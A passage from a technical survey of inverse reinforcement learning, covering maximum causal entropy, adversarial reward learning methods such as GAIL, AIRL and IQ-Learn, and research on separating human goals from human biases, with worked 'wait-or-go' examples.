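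| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method, searches for costs that make the demonstrated route better than its rivals by a margin, and does not produce probabilities. The maximum entropy model beat all the others by statistically significant amounts. In predicting the single most likely route, it was only about one percentage point better than the best alternative. Its advantage was larger for probabilities, where a gap of 1.06 in log-probability means it gave the actual route 2.9 times the probability, on geometric average.

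These scores measure how well the model predicts routes in the city it was trained on. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward function, so the experiment could not check whether the inferred one was correct.

### What goes wrong when transitions are random

The taxi model treated the roads as deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the left-hand road. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues had only an approximation, which multiplies exp(θ·f_ζ) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. They justified it by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

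The approximation can be wrong even for a single choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 3 for certain, and the other gives 6 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. Both are worth 3 on average, so a soft-optimal agent picks each half the time. Under the approximation, the certain option has weight e³ ≈ 20.1 and the toss has weight ½e⁶ + ½e⁰ ≈ 202.2, so the agent picks the toss 91 per cent of the time. If the reward for winning the toss is unknown and someone picks each option half the time, using the approximation to infer that reward gives 3.67 instead of 6.

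In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) identified the problem. The earlier approach replaces the expected value of the next state, E[V(s′)], with log E[exp V(s′)]. This treats the agent as if it could choose its next state but incurred a penalty of −log P(s′ | s, a) for overriding chance. Here the penalty for a guaranteed win is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which makes the toss worth about 5.31, almost the full prize.

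The formula being approximated has a different fault. It treats the agent as if it knew the outcome of every possible action before choosing. The formula fixes these outcomes in advance, applies the deterministic model to each set of outcomes, and then averages the results. In the coin example, the agent picks the toss 95 per cent of the time when the coin is going to come up heads and 5 per cent of the time when it is going to come up tails. This averages to the correct overall frequency of one half, but only because the example is symmetric.

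The correction is to maximise causal entropy, in which the probability of each action depends only on what the agent has seen so far:

H(π) = E_π[−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the ordinary entropy therefore rewards an agent for seeking out randomness in the environment. In the coin example, the toss would gain a bonus of log 2, and the agent would pick it two times in three even though the reward does not favour it. When transitions are deterministic, the extra term is zero and the 2008 and 2010 models are identical for undiscounted problems of fixed length, so the correction does not change the taxi results.

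Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that the policy with the highest causal entropy obeys the soft value equations, with γ = 1 and a fixed final date. They also justified this policy by its worst-case performance as a forecast, without assuming that entropy is desirable in itself. Suppose a forecaster knows the transition probabilities and the average feature counts, and an adversary picks the demonstrator's policy from all those consistent with them. The maximum causal entropy policy is then the forecast with the smallest worst-case log-loss, where log-loss is the average of −log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actions taken.

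A simulation compared the two approaches using three agents that chased and avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, where an attempted move could fail with a probability of up to 80%. The agents followed policies that were optimal for a randomly drawn planning horizon, so neither model described them exactly. The causal model consistently predicted their actions better than the older model across six settings.

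### The duality theorem

Maximum likelihood requires assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward, whereas the maximum entropy principle requires only average feature counts and no reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a; θ) = θ·φ(s, a), a short proof shows that the two lead to the same policy.

Write μ_demo for the demonstrator's feature expectations. With discounting, the entropy problem is

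maximise over π:  H(π) = E_π[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]  subject to  μ(π) = μ_demo.

A Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price θ for each feature:

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ_demo).

For a fixed θ, the terms that depend on the policy are H(π) + θ·μ(π), which is expected discounted reward plus entropy bonuses. Maximising over π is therefore exactly the inner problem of ML-IRL. Its solution is the soft-optimal policy π_θ, and its maximum is the soft value at the start. The dual function is what remains:

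g(θ) = max over π of Λ(π, θ) = E[V_θ(s₀)] − θ·μ_demo.

The dual function equals −L(θ), because the expected log-likelihood is the demonstrator's reward minus the soft value. Minimising the dual function is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood, and the multipliers are the reward weights.

The two optimal values also agree. Any policy that satisfies the constraint has H(π) = Λ(π, θ) ≤ g(θ), so no such policy can have entropy above −L(θ), whatever θ is. Now let θ⋆ maximise L. The gradient of L is μ_demo − μ(π_θ), which is zero at θ⋆, so the policy π_θ⋆ matches the features and its entropy equals g(θ⋆). It reaches the upper limit, and hence

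H(π⋆) = −L(θ⋆).

In wait-or-go with θ = 2, the randomness bonuses were worth 1.69 and the log-likelihood was −1.69.

The proof assumes that a finite θ⋆ exists. No finite θ⋆ exists when only a policy that gives some action zero probability can match the features, as with the single record of an immediate "go". Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey exclude such cases by requiring that the constraint be achievable and that every action have positive probability.

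A multiplier is also the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the analyst requires more of a feature. If the required frequency of "go" rises from 0.795 to 0.805, the maximum entropy drops by about 0.02, which is θ = 2 times the change. Someone who accepts only the entropy argument can read θ as this rate without believing that the demonstrator wants anything. The theorem shows that the multipliers equal the fitted reward weights, but this equality is not evidence that the demonstrator maximises a reward.

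The result took some time to reach this form. The 2008 paper relied on Jaynes's general equivalence between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood, which Zeng and colleagues call a heuristic argument here because the distribution over paths was an approximation. The 2010 paper covered causal entropy up to a fixed final date. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the entropy problem to discounted rewards without a final date, and Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in a longer paper of the same title, showed how to rewrite it as a convex problem. Zeng and colleagues then proved in 2022 that discounted ML-IRL is its Lagrangian dual and that the optimal values agree. (Their theorem has L(θ⋆) = H(π⋆), without the minus sign. A log-likelihood cannot be positive and an entropy cannot be negative, and their own proof supplies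 the sign.)

### What concavity guarantees

With linear rewards, L is a concave function of θ. For any fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is linear in θ. The soft value is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex, and L is concave because it is a linear function minus the soft value. Any stationary point is therefore a global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable steps cannot get stuck at a worse solution. At the maximum the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies. In the same environment, the learned policy has the same expected reward as the demonstrator under every weighting of the features.

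Concavity doesn't make the solution unique. When the reward w for "wait" is also unknown, L has the same maximum value everywhere on the line θ = 2 + 10w, and the point gradient ascent reaches on that line depends on where it started.

If the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, as with a neural network, the soft value is still convex in the rewards but need not be convex in θ. Suppose the reward for going is θ² instead of θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-likelihood is 2θ times the gap between the demonstrator's frequency of going and the model's. At θ = 0 the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves, even though the demonstrator's frequency is 0.795 and the model's is 0.664, and the log-likelihood is −1.80, below the −1.69 reached at θ = ±√2.

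The performance guarantee also fails when the reward is a neural network, because a zero gradient no longer means that the features match, as it does with a linear reward. A large mismatch may remain even though no small change to the parameters would reduce it to first order.

Even for linear rewards, the argument is about the demonstrator's true averages. If averages over a finite record replace them, the dual of the entropy problem is the surrogate objective. That objective is always concave, while the likelihood of the recorded actions may not be.

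## 2011–2021: learning rewards without solving the full decision problem each time

Even when the likelihood is concave, every step of gradient ascent needs the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Rust's computer took about a minute to find this policy for 90 mileage states. A seven-joint robot arm has a position and a speed for each joint, and dividing each of these 14 quantities into only ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ states. The transition probabilities are also usually unknown, so the robot has to learn each policy by trial and error. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the nested methods as dual ascent on the maximum entropy problem, a method that works well only when the inner problem takes little computation to solve.

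Early likelihood methods in machine learning solved the full decision problem each time they updated the reward. Babes, Marivate and colleagues did this after each step along the likelihood gradient in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011). They also grouped demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward, to handle demonstrators with different aims. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier likelihood algorithms as heuristic nested loops without theoretical analysis. Over the following decade, researchers replaced the inner solution with methods that need less computation, though some of these no longer produce a reusable reward.

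### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the likelihood objective and estimated its expensive part from samples. They used the path model of 2008, with R(τ; θ) as the total reward of a trajectory τ. (They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The average log-likelihood of N demonstrations is

(1/N) Σᵢ R(τᵢ; θ) − log Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up exp(R) over all possible trajectories. If an algorithm draws M trajectories from a known distribution q, it can estimate

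Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ; θ))/q(τⱼ).

The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. If a million trajectories earn 0 and one earns 14, that one makes up 55 per cent of Z, because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. A uniform sample of a hundred trajectories will almost always miss it, and the estimate will be less than half the true value. About one such sample in 10,000 will include it, making the estimate about 5,500 times too large.

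The ideal q is proportional to exp(R), which is the soft-optimal distribution that the algorithm is designed to avoid computing. Finn and colleagues approach it gradually. In each round, the robot runs its current policy a few times, the algorithm updates the reward using all the trajectories so far, and the policy is then moved one limited step towards higher reward instead of being solved for in full. With small batches, the algorithm also has to include the demonstrations among the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise a neural network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without any nearby sample to raise the estimate of Z, and the objective grows without limit.

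The researchers tested this on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack with 100 per cent success, and new policies trained on the finished reward also succeeded every time. Pouring almonds into a cup was harder. The policy learned alongside the reward succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time, but new policies trained on the finished reward succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the reward explained the demonstrations only locally, and that one could keep the policy and discard the reward. Part of the reward also came from their own assumptions, since they penalised rewards that changed abruptly or failed to rise steadily during a demonstration.

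### GAIL: matching behaviour with a classifier

Learning a reward may be unnecessary if only the policy will be used. Ho and Ermon worked instead with the occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a), the discounted frequency with which policy π visits state s and takes action a. Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy. If every state–action pair has its own feature, matching features means matching the whole occupancy measure, so maximum-likelihood IRL with an unrestricted reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy. However, exactly matching a finite set of demonstrations would rule out every state–action pair missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore minimised a distance between the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures.

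Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier called a discriminator. Let D(s, a) be its estimate of the probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator and not the learner. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round.) GAIL solves

min over π, max over D:  E_demo[Σₜ γᵗ log D(sₜ, aₜ)] + E_π[Σₜ γᵗ log(1 − D(sₜ, aₜ))] − λH(π).

With the best possible D, the first two terms measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence is zero only when they are equal. The algorithm alternates a gradient step on D with a policy step that uses −log(1 − D) as the reward. In Ho and Ermon's simulations, the whole procedure needed about as much experience as training the demonstrator by reinforcement learning. A nested method would need a similar reinforcement learning run for every reward update.

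The discriminator's usefulness as a reward disappears when training succeeds. For a fixed policy, setting the derivative of ρ_demo log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to zero gives

D(s, a) = ρ_demo(s, a)/(ρ_demo(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

So D depends on the learner's current policy as much as on the demonstrator. In wait-or-go, with a demonstrator who has θ = 2 and goes with probability 0.279, the best discriminator is:

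| Learner's probability of "go" | D for "go" | D for "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.279 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.390 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

A learner that goes too rarely gets more reward for going, and one that goes too often gets more for waiting. Once the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's, both actions earn log 2 ≈ 0.69. In a problem that never ends, the case Ho and Ermon's theory covers, a constant reward makes all policies equally good. In wait-or-go it is misleading because the reward stops when the agent goes, so a new soft-optimal agent trained on it would go with probability 0.002.

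Convergence proofs for GAIL show that the learned policy becomes indistinguishable from the demonstrator's in expectation, but they don't address whether the reward is correct, as *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### AIRL: a reward inside the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward would survive. In its basic version their method, AIRL, uses

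D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a))/(exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

The algorithm already has the learner's action probabilities π, so it trains only f. When the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's and D is one half everywhere, f(s, a) must equal log π_demo(a | s), which still varies by action. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Each policy update is therefore one step on the inner problem of maximum-likelihood IRL, with f as the reward, instead of a full solution. An earlier proposal applied the same idea to whole trajectories, but Fu and colleagues found it too noisy to learn well.

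AIRL was meant to maximise the likelihood, but Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) showed in *f-IRL* that AIRL's gradient is a biased estimate of the likelihood gradient until the learner matches the demonstrator. They also reported that AIRL performed poorly on simulated locomotion tasks even after extensive tuning, whereas Fu and colleagues had found it about as good as GAIL.

In wait-or-go, f ends up at −1.28 for "go" and −0.33 for "wait". A soft-optimal agent with these rewards chooses "go" with probability 0.279, so no test in the original environment would reveal a problem. But f only reflects how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in that environment. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the training environment.

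### f-IRL: matching the states visited

Ni and colleagues trace the difference between GAIL and maximum-likelihood IRL to the order of optimisation. Maximum-likelihood IRL finds the best policy for a given reward, whereas GAIL finds the best discriminator for a given policy, so the discriminator becomes obsolete when the policy changes. Their method, f-IRL, returns to optimising the policy for a given reward. It uses a reward that depends only on the state, and minimises a divergence between the demonstrator's state distribution, ρ_demo(s), and the state distribution under the soft-optimal policy, ρ_θ(s).

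For trajectories of T steps and temperature λ, the gradient of the divergence is

(1/(λT)) Cov_θ(Σₜ h(ρ_demo(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r(sₜ; θ)),

where Cov_θ is the covariance over the model's trajectories and h is a decreasing function that depends on the choice of divergence. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the demonstrator's distribution from the model's, h(u) = −u. Gradient descent thus raises the reward along trajectories through states that the demonstrator visits more often than the model does. The derivation relies on the path formula of 2008, so it is exact only if the transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed.

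The formula still assumes a soft-optimal policy. In one experiment, Ni and colleagues approximated this policy with ten episodes of training in each round, starting from the previous policy and reusing old data. This saves most of the inner computation, but Zeng and colleagues note that the paper does not prove that the shortcut converges. The learned reward is reusable, since policies trained on it from scratch earned 82 to 102 per cent of the demonstrator's return in four simulated locomotion tasks. The method also needs no record of actions, and an engineer can replace the demonstrations with a target distribution over states, such as one that avoids dangerous areas.

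### IQ-Learn: reading a reward off a value function

The soft value equations normally lead from a reward to Q. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, ran them backwards:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Here V is the soft value computed from Q. Any Q is soft-optimal for the reward in this formula, and the policy is exp(Q − V) as before. The algorithm therefore only has to search over Q, without solving the inner problem separately. The objective is concave in a table of Q values, though not generally in the weights of a neural network. When actions are continuous, computing V exactly is impractical, so the algorithm trains a separate policy alongside Q and has to solve part of the inner problem again.

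With a quadratic penalty of weight c, the version for a fixed set of demonstrations maximises

E_demo[Q(s, a) − V(s)] − c E_demo[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²].

The first term is the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, which is the objective that behavioural cloning maximises. With unlimited data and a flexible Q, this term determines the policy but does not determine the reward, because adding the same number to every Q value in a state changes the reward without changing the policy. The penalty favours small rewards among those that fit.

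In the wait-or-go example, any V fits the behaviour if the reward is V − 1.275 for "go" and 0.1V − 0.328 for "wait". The demonstrator's true rewards, 2 for "go" and 0 for "wait", correspond to V = 3.275. A very weak penalty instead selects V ≈ 1.33, which gives rewards of 0.05 for "go" and −0.19 for "wait".

Errors in Q add to the problem. Zeng and colleagues criticise IQ-Learn for computing the reward from an approximate Q that does not strictly satisfy the soft value equations. With γ = 0.99, Q can be a hundred times as large as the reward, so a 1 per cent error in Q can be as large as the reward. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards on a simulated hopping robot, but a high correlation in the training environment does not show that the reward will work in another.

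### What happens when the environment changes

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Along a trajectory these terms cancel, as the soft values did in the likelihood. But a reward that depends only on the state and action must include the value of Φ at the next state the action led to during training, and that value is wrong if the action later leads to a different state.

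AIRL's reward of −0.33 for waiting is an example. It equals 0.9 × 3.275 − 3.275, where the first term is the discounted value of being able to choose again. At a deadline there is no further choice, so the correct number would be −3.275. The table shows what each reward predicts in the original problem and when the next decision is the last:

| Reward | "Wait" | "Go" | Probability of "go", original | Probability of "go", deadline |
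|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's own | 0 | 2 | 0.279 | 0.88 |
| GAIL, after matching | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| AIRL, basic version | −0.33 | −1.28 | 0.279 | 0.28 |
| IQ-Learn, very weak penalty | −0.19 | 0.05 | 0.279 | 0.56 |

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) objects that adversarial rewards generally depend on both the environment's dynamics and the learner's policy. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards also depend on the dynamics. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides indirect support by showing that the Q-values of agents trained to pursue many goals can contain enough information to reconstruct how their environment works.

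The best way to separate the reward from shaping terms is to let the reward depend only on the state. The full version of AIRL sets f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can absorb the shaping terms and g is the reward to keep. IQ-Learn also has a state-only variant.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state solves the deadline problem if that assumption is true. Suppose the person receives a at each step while waiting and b at each step after going. Going is then worth a + 0.9b/0.1 = a + 9b. The observed behaviour requires θ = 2 + 10w, where w is the reward for waiting, so a + 9b = 2 + 10a and b = a + 0.222. The only unknown left is a, a constant shared by both rewards. Someone who misses the deadline waits for ever and receives 10a in total, while going gives 10a + 2, so the predicted probability of going is 0.88 for every a. This prediction depends on treating the prize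 as a lasting benefit of having gone, which cannot be confirmed from the observed choices. A state-only reward also cannot represent a dislike of effort or fuel use that depends on the action.

Fu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for true rewards that depend only on the state. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they require a chain of such links between every pair of states. This condition is not quite sufficient when transitions are random. If both available actions lead to the same two states with equal probability, those states are linked, but the choice of action doesn't reveal which state the demonstrator prefers. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the condition in terms of matrix rank.

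In Fu and colleagues' hardest transfer test, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant", and the new agent had to run with two legs shrunk and disabled. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for reusing GAIL's policy. On the same test, Ni and colleagues reported 141.1 for f-IRL and 145.5 for maximum entropy IRL with a state-only neural reward. (Their figure for GAIL, −29.9, appears to come from Fu and colleagues' maze experiment.) The similar scores for the three learned rewards suggest that the state-only restriction mattered more than the choice of algorithm, though all three were less than half the score for the true reward.

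*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls GAIL the best-known work of its kind. GAIL, f-IRL and IQ-Learn remain common baselines for newer methods, and AIRL remains a common baseline in tests of reward transfer. Guided cost learning now appears mainly as a predecessor.

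## From 2015: telling a person's goals from a person's mistakes

Every likelihood so far has assumed a soft-optimal demonstrator, whose only mistakes are random. The estimate depends on this assumption even when the data are perfect. In wait-or-go, the formula θ = log p − log(1 − p)/(1 − γ) gives θ = 2 for someone who goes 27.9 per cent of the time if their discount factor is 0.9, but θ ≈ −0.62 if it is 0.5. An observer who assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 would conclude that the person wants something they would rather avoid. The same mistake can also exaggerate a want. A person with γ = 0.5 and θ = 2 goes 69 per cent of the time, and the observer would infer θ ≈ 11.5.

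Economists used their estimates to predict behaviour. From 2015, several AI safety researchers considered a more demanding use, in which an AI system infers what people want and then pursues it for them. A model that predicts every action correctly can still be wrong about what people want.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argued that inferring what a person wants was a wide-open problem even with all the practical obstacles removed. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only had to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

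A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine must also identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the model's accuracy doesn't determine which ones are. This is why Christiano wrote that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Christiano thought a simple error model was roughly right in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally, but doubted that this would extend to designing a city or running a company.

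In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described more ordinary mistakes an observer can make. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes the person knew the opening hours, the best explanation is that the person likes walking. An observer who overestimates what someone can do will likewise mistake inability for reluctance.

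In a simulated example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A consistent planner would do it on the first day or never. After Alice had waited six days, a model that assumed noisy optimality gave a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly its starting value. A second model, which allowed for a bias towards the present, never gave a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

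Long plans make the problem worse. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small error about how the work leads to that goal could easily predict fewer days correctly.

### The planner–reward theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this worry as a theorem. They define a planner p as a function that takes a person's reward function R and returns a policy, so p contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

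The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: let p return π whatever reward it receives. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because this planner can return whatever the person does in each of them. (Under a correct model of the demonstrator, by contrast, new environments can remove much of the ambiguity.)

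All of these pairs fit the wait-or-go behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for "go" | Probability of "go" | Best policy for that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 0.279 | Go at once |
| Soft-optimal, γ = 0.5 | −0.62 | 0.279 | Never go |
| Soft-optimal for the opposite of the reward, γ = 0.9 | −2 | 0.279 | Never go |
| Ignores the reward | Any number | 0.279 | Depends on the number |

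Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last one degenerate. Another degenerate pair combines a greedy planner, which maximizes only the next reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. AIRL's basic reward is a soft version of this reward function.

Suppose a helper acts for the person without knowing whether θ is 2 or −2, and goes with discounted frequency f. The helper loses 2(1 − f) if θ is 2, and 2f if θ is −2. These losses add up to 2, the worst possible loss, so at least one is 1 or more. The same argument shows that whenever a reward function and its negative are both possible, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst case.

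### Does simplicity help?

Results of this kind usually disappear once we prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and the argument has three steps:

1. Take any pair (p, R) that fits. Running p on R gives the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with one short addition.
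2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "return this policy" with a reward of zero.
3. So no pair that fits can be shorter than the degenerate pair by more than the length of those extra instructions.

The reversed pair is just as easy to build. It needs only two minus signs, one on the reward and one inside the planner.

"A few instructions" can still matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a ten-bit gap is a factor of 1,024, and simplicity might favour the sensible pair over its reversal by that much. But the gap depends on the programming language, and a language with minimisation as its basic operation would favour the reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which behaviours are mistakes and by how much. One such mistake appeared in an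 experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. Their argument about length is only a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined the sensible pair.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a person's goals can never be distinguished from their mistakes. Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour does compute a reward and then plan badly. The degenerate planner contains that whole program, including the reward, but all of it is classed as part of the planner. We therefore can't separate the person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone, but we might be able to if we also knew what was happening in their head.

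### Evidence and assumptions that could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of such evidence. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one pair of hidden cards can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has a winning hand. The same action therefore fits two reward functions that are exact opposites.

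If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. Reading the code works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. To do the same with a brain, we would first have to decide which signals represent the chance of winning.

The other reply is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from observation. People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. But a weak assumption may not be enough. In the table above, assuming that nobody works against their own reward rules out θ = −2 but leaves both 2 and −0.62.

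Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a stronger one, resource rationality, which treats apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and thought. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. This would count against the reversed planner, because reliably finding the worst action takes as much thought as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

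Some decision problems need weaker assumptions than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people trade one kind of mistake against the other when they make single yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts for certain. It shows that this trade-off is easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertainty can make it possible to identify the trade-off exactly, even for people who decide suboptimally. The analysis does not cover sequences of decisions.

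### Writing the bias into the model

A researcher who knows which bias to expect can include it in the likelihood. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. They will therefore plan to wait for the $110, then abandon that plan when the $100 becomes available.

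In their example, someone walks through a small town to get something to eat. A "naive" walker heads for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues used three walks to fit a model that allowed for both types. Two walks ended at the doughnut shop, and one reached the café by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

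Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 (54 per cent) also thought the walker preferred the café, which is too narrow a majority to show that most people would. The paper gives a 95 per cent margin of 7 points, but for 50 people that is about one standard error. In another experiment, people who weren't told what the walker knew tended to explain the route by ignorance or simple preference more than by temptation. The walker was invented, so these experiments can only compare the model with human opinion.

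Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated demonstrators with known rewards to separate the effect of a bias from the effect of modelling that bias wrongly. They changed one part of the value equation at a time to produce short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control and several other biases. In 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, an observer who knew the bias often learned more from a biased demonstrator than from a perfect one. With enough data, this was true for some setting of every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

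A bias can make behaviour vary with the reward where optimal behaviour doesn't, as the noise did in wait-or-go. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had. The observer's average log-loss was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 from guessing uniformly. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, depending on how much they valued speed. The log-loss fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of one half.

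When the observer treated biased demonstrators as noisily optimal, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A rough model of the bias avoided much of this loss. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to do better than assuming noisy optimality, even when the observer had the strength wrong.

### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because of the planner–reward theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks, and they tried adding either the assumption that the observer knows the true reward on some tasks or the assumption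 that the demonstrator is close to optimal. To implement the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

They tested six simulated demonstrators, one optimal and five biased, with and without added noise, on 14-by-14 grids. Each method had 8,000 demonstrated policies. The scores below average Shah and colleagues' results within each group. They show how much true reward an optimal planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

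| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes noisy optimality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns planner, 7,000 rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns planner, starts near-optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learns planner, no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning, no learned bias | 96 | 48 | 72 |

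Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Without the near-optimal start it failed completely, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They based this on the optimal demonstrator, for which exact planning scored 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. Their full results are more favourable to learning. Exact planning did well on biased demonstrators that made no random errors, but its score dropped to 9 per cent for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator. An agent can also score highly on these grids by reaching a single good square, so a crude estimate of the reward often suffices.

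### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Any practical model of people will be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward. They assumed that the correct model would identify a unique reward, which excludes the usual ambiguity between rewards that explain the same behavior.

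Their first theorem is a discouraging result for continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but whose true parameters are so far from the estimate that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. This demonstrator follows the assumed model except at one distant value of θ, where the policy has a tall, narrow spike of probability added at each recorded action. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly change the policy, yet they make that θ the best explanation of the data. Such a demonstrator is very contrived, and the construction doesn't work when the only actions are "wait" and "go".

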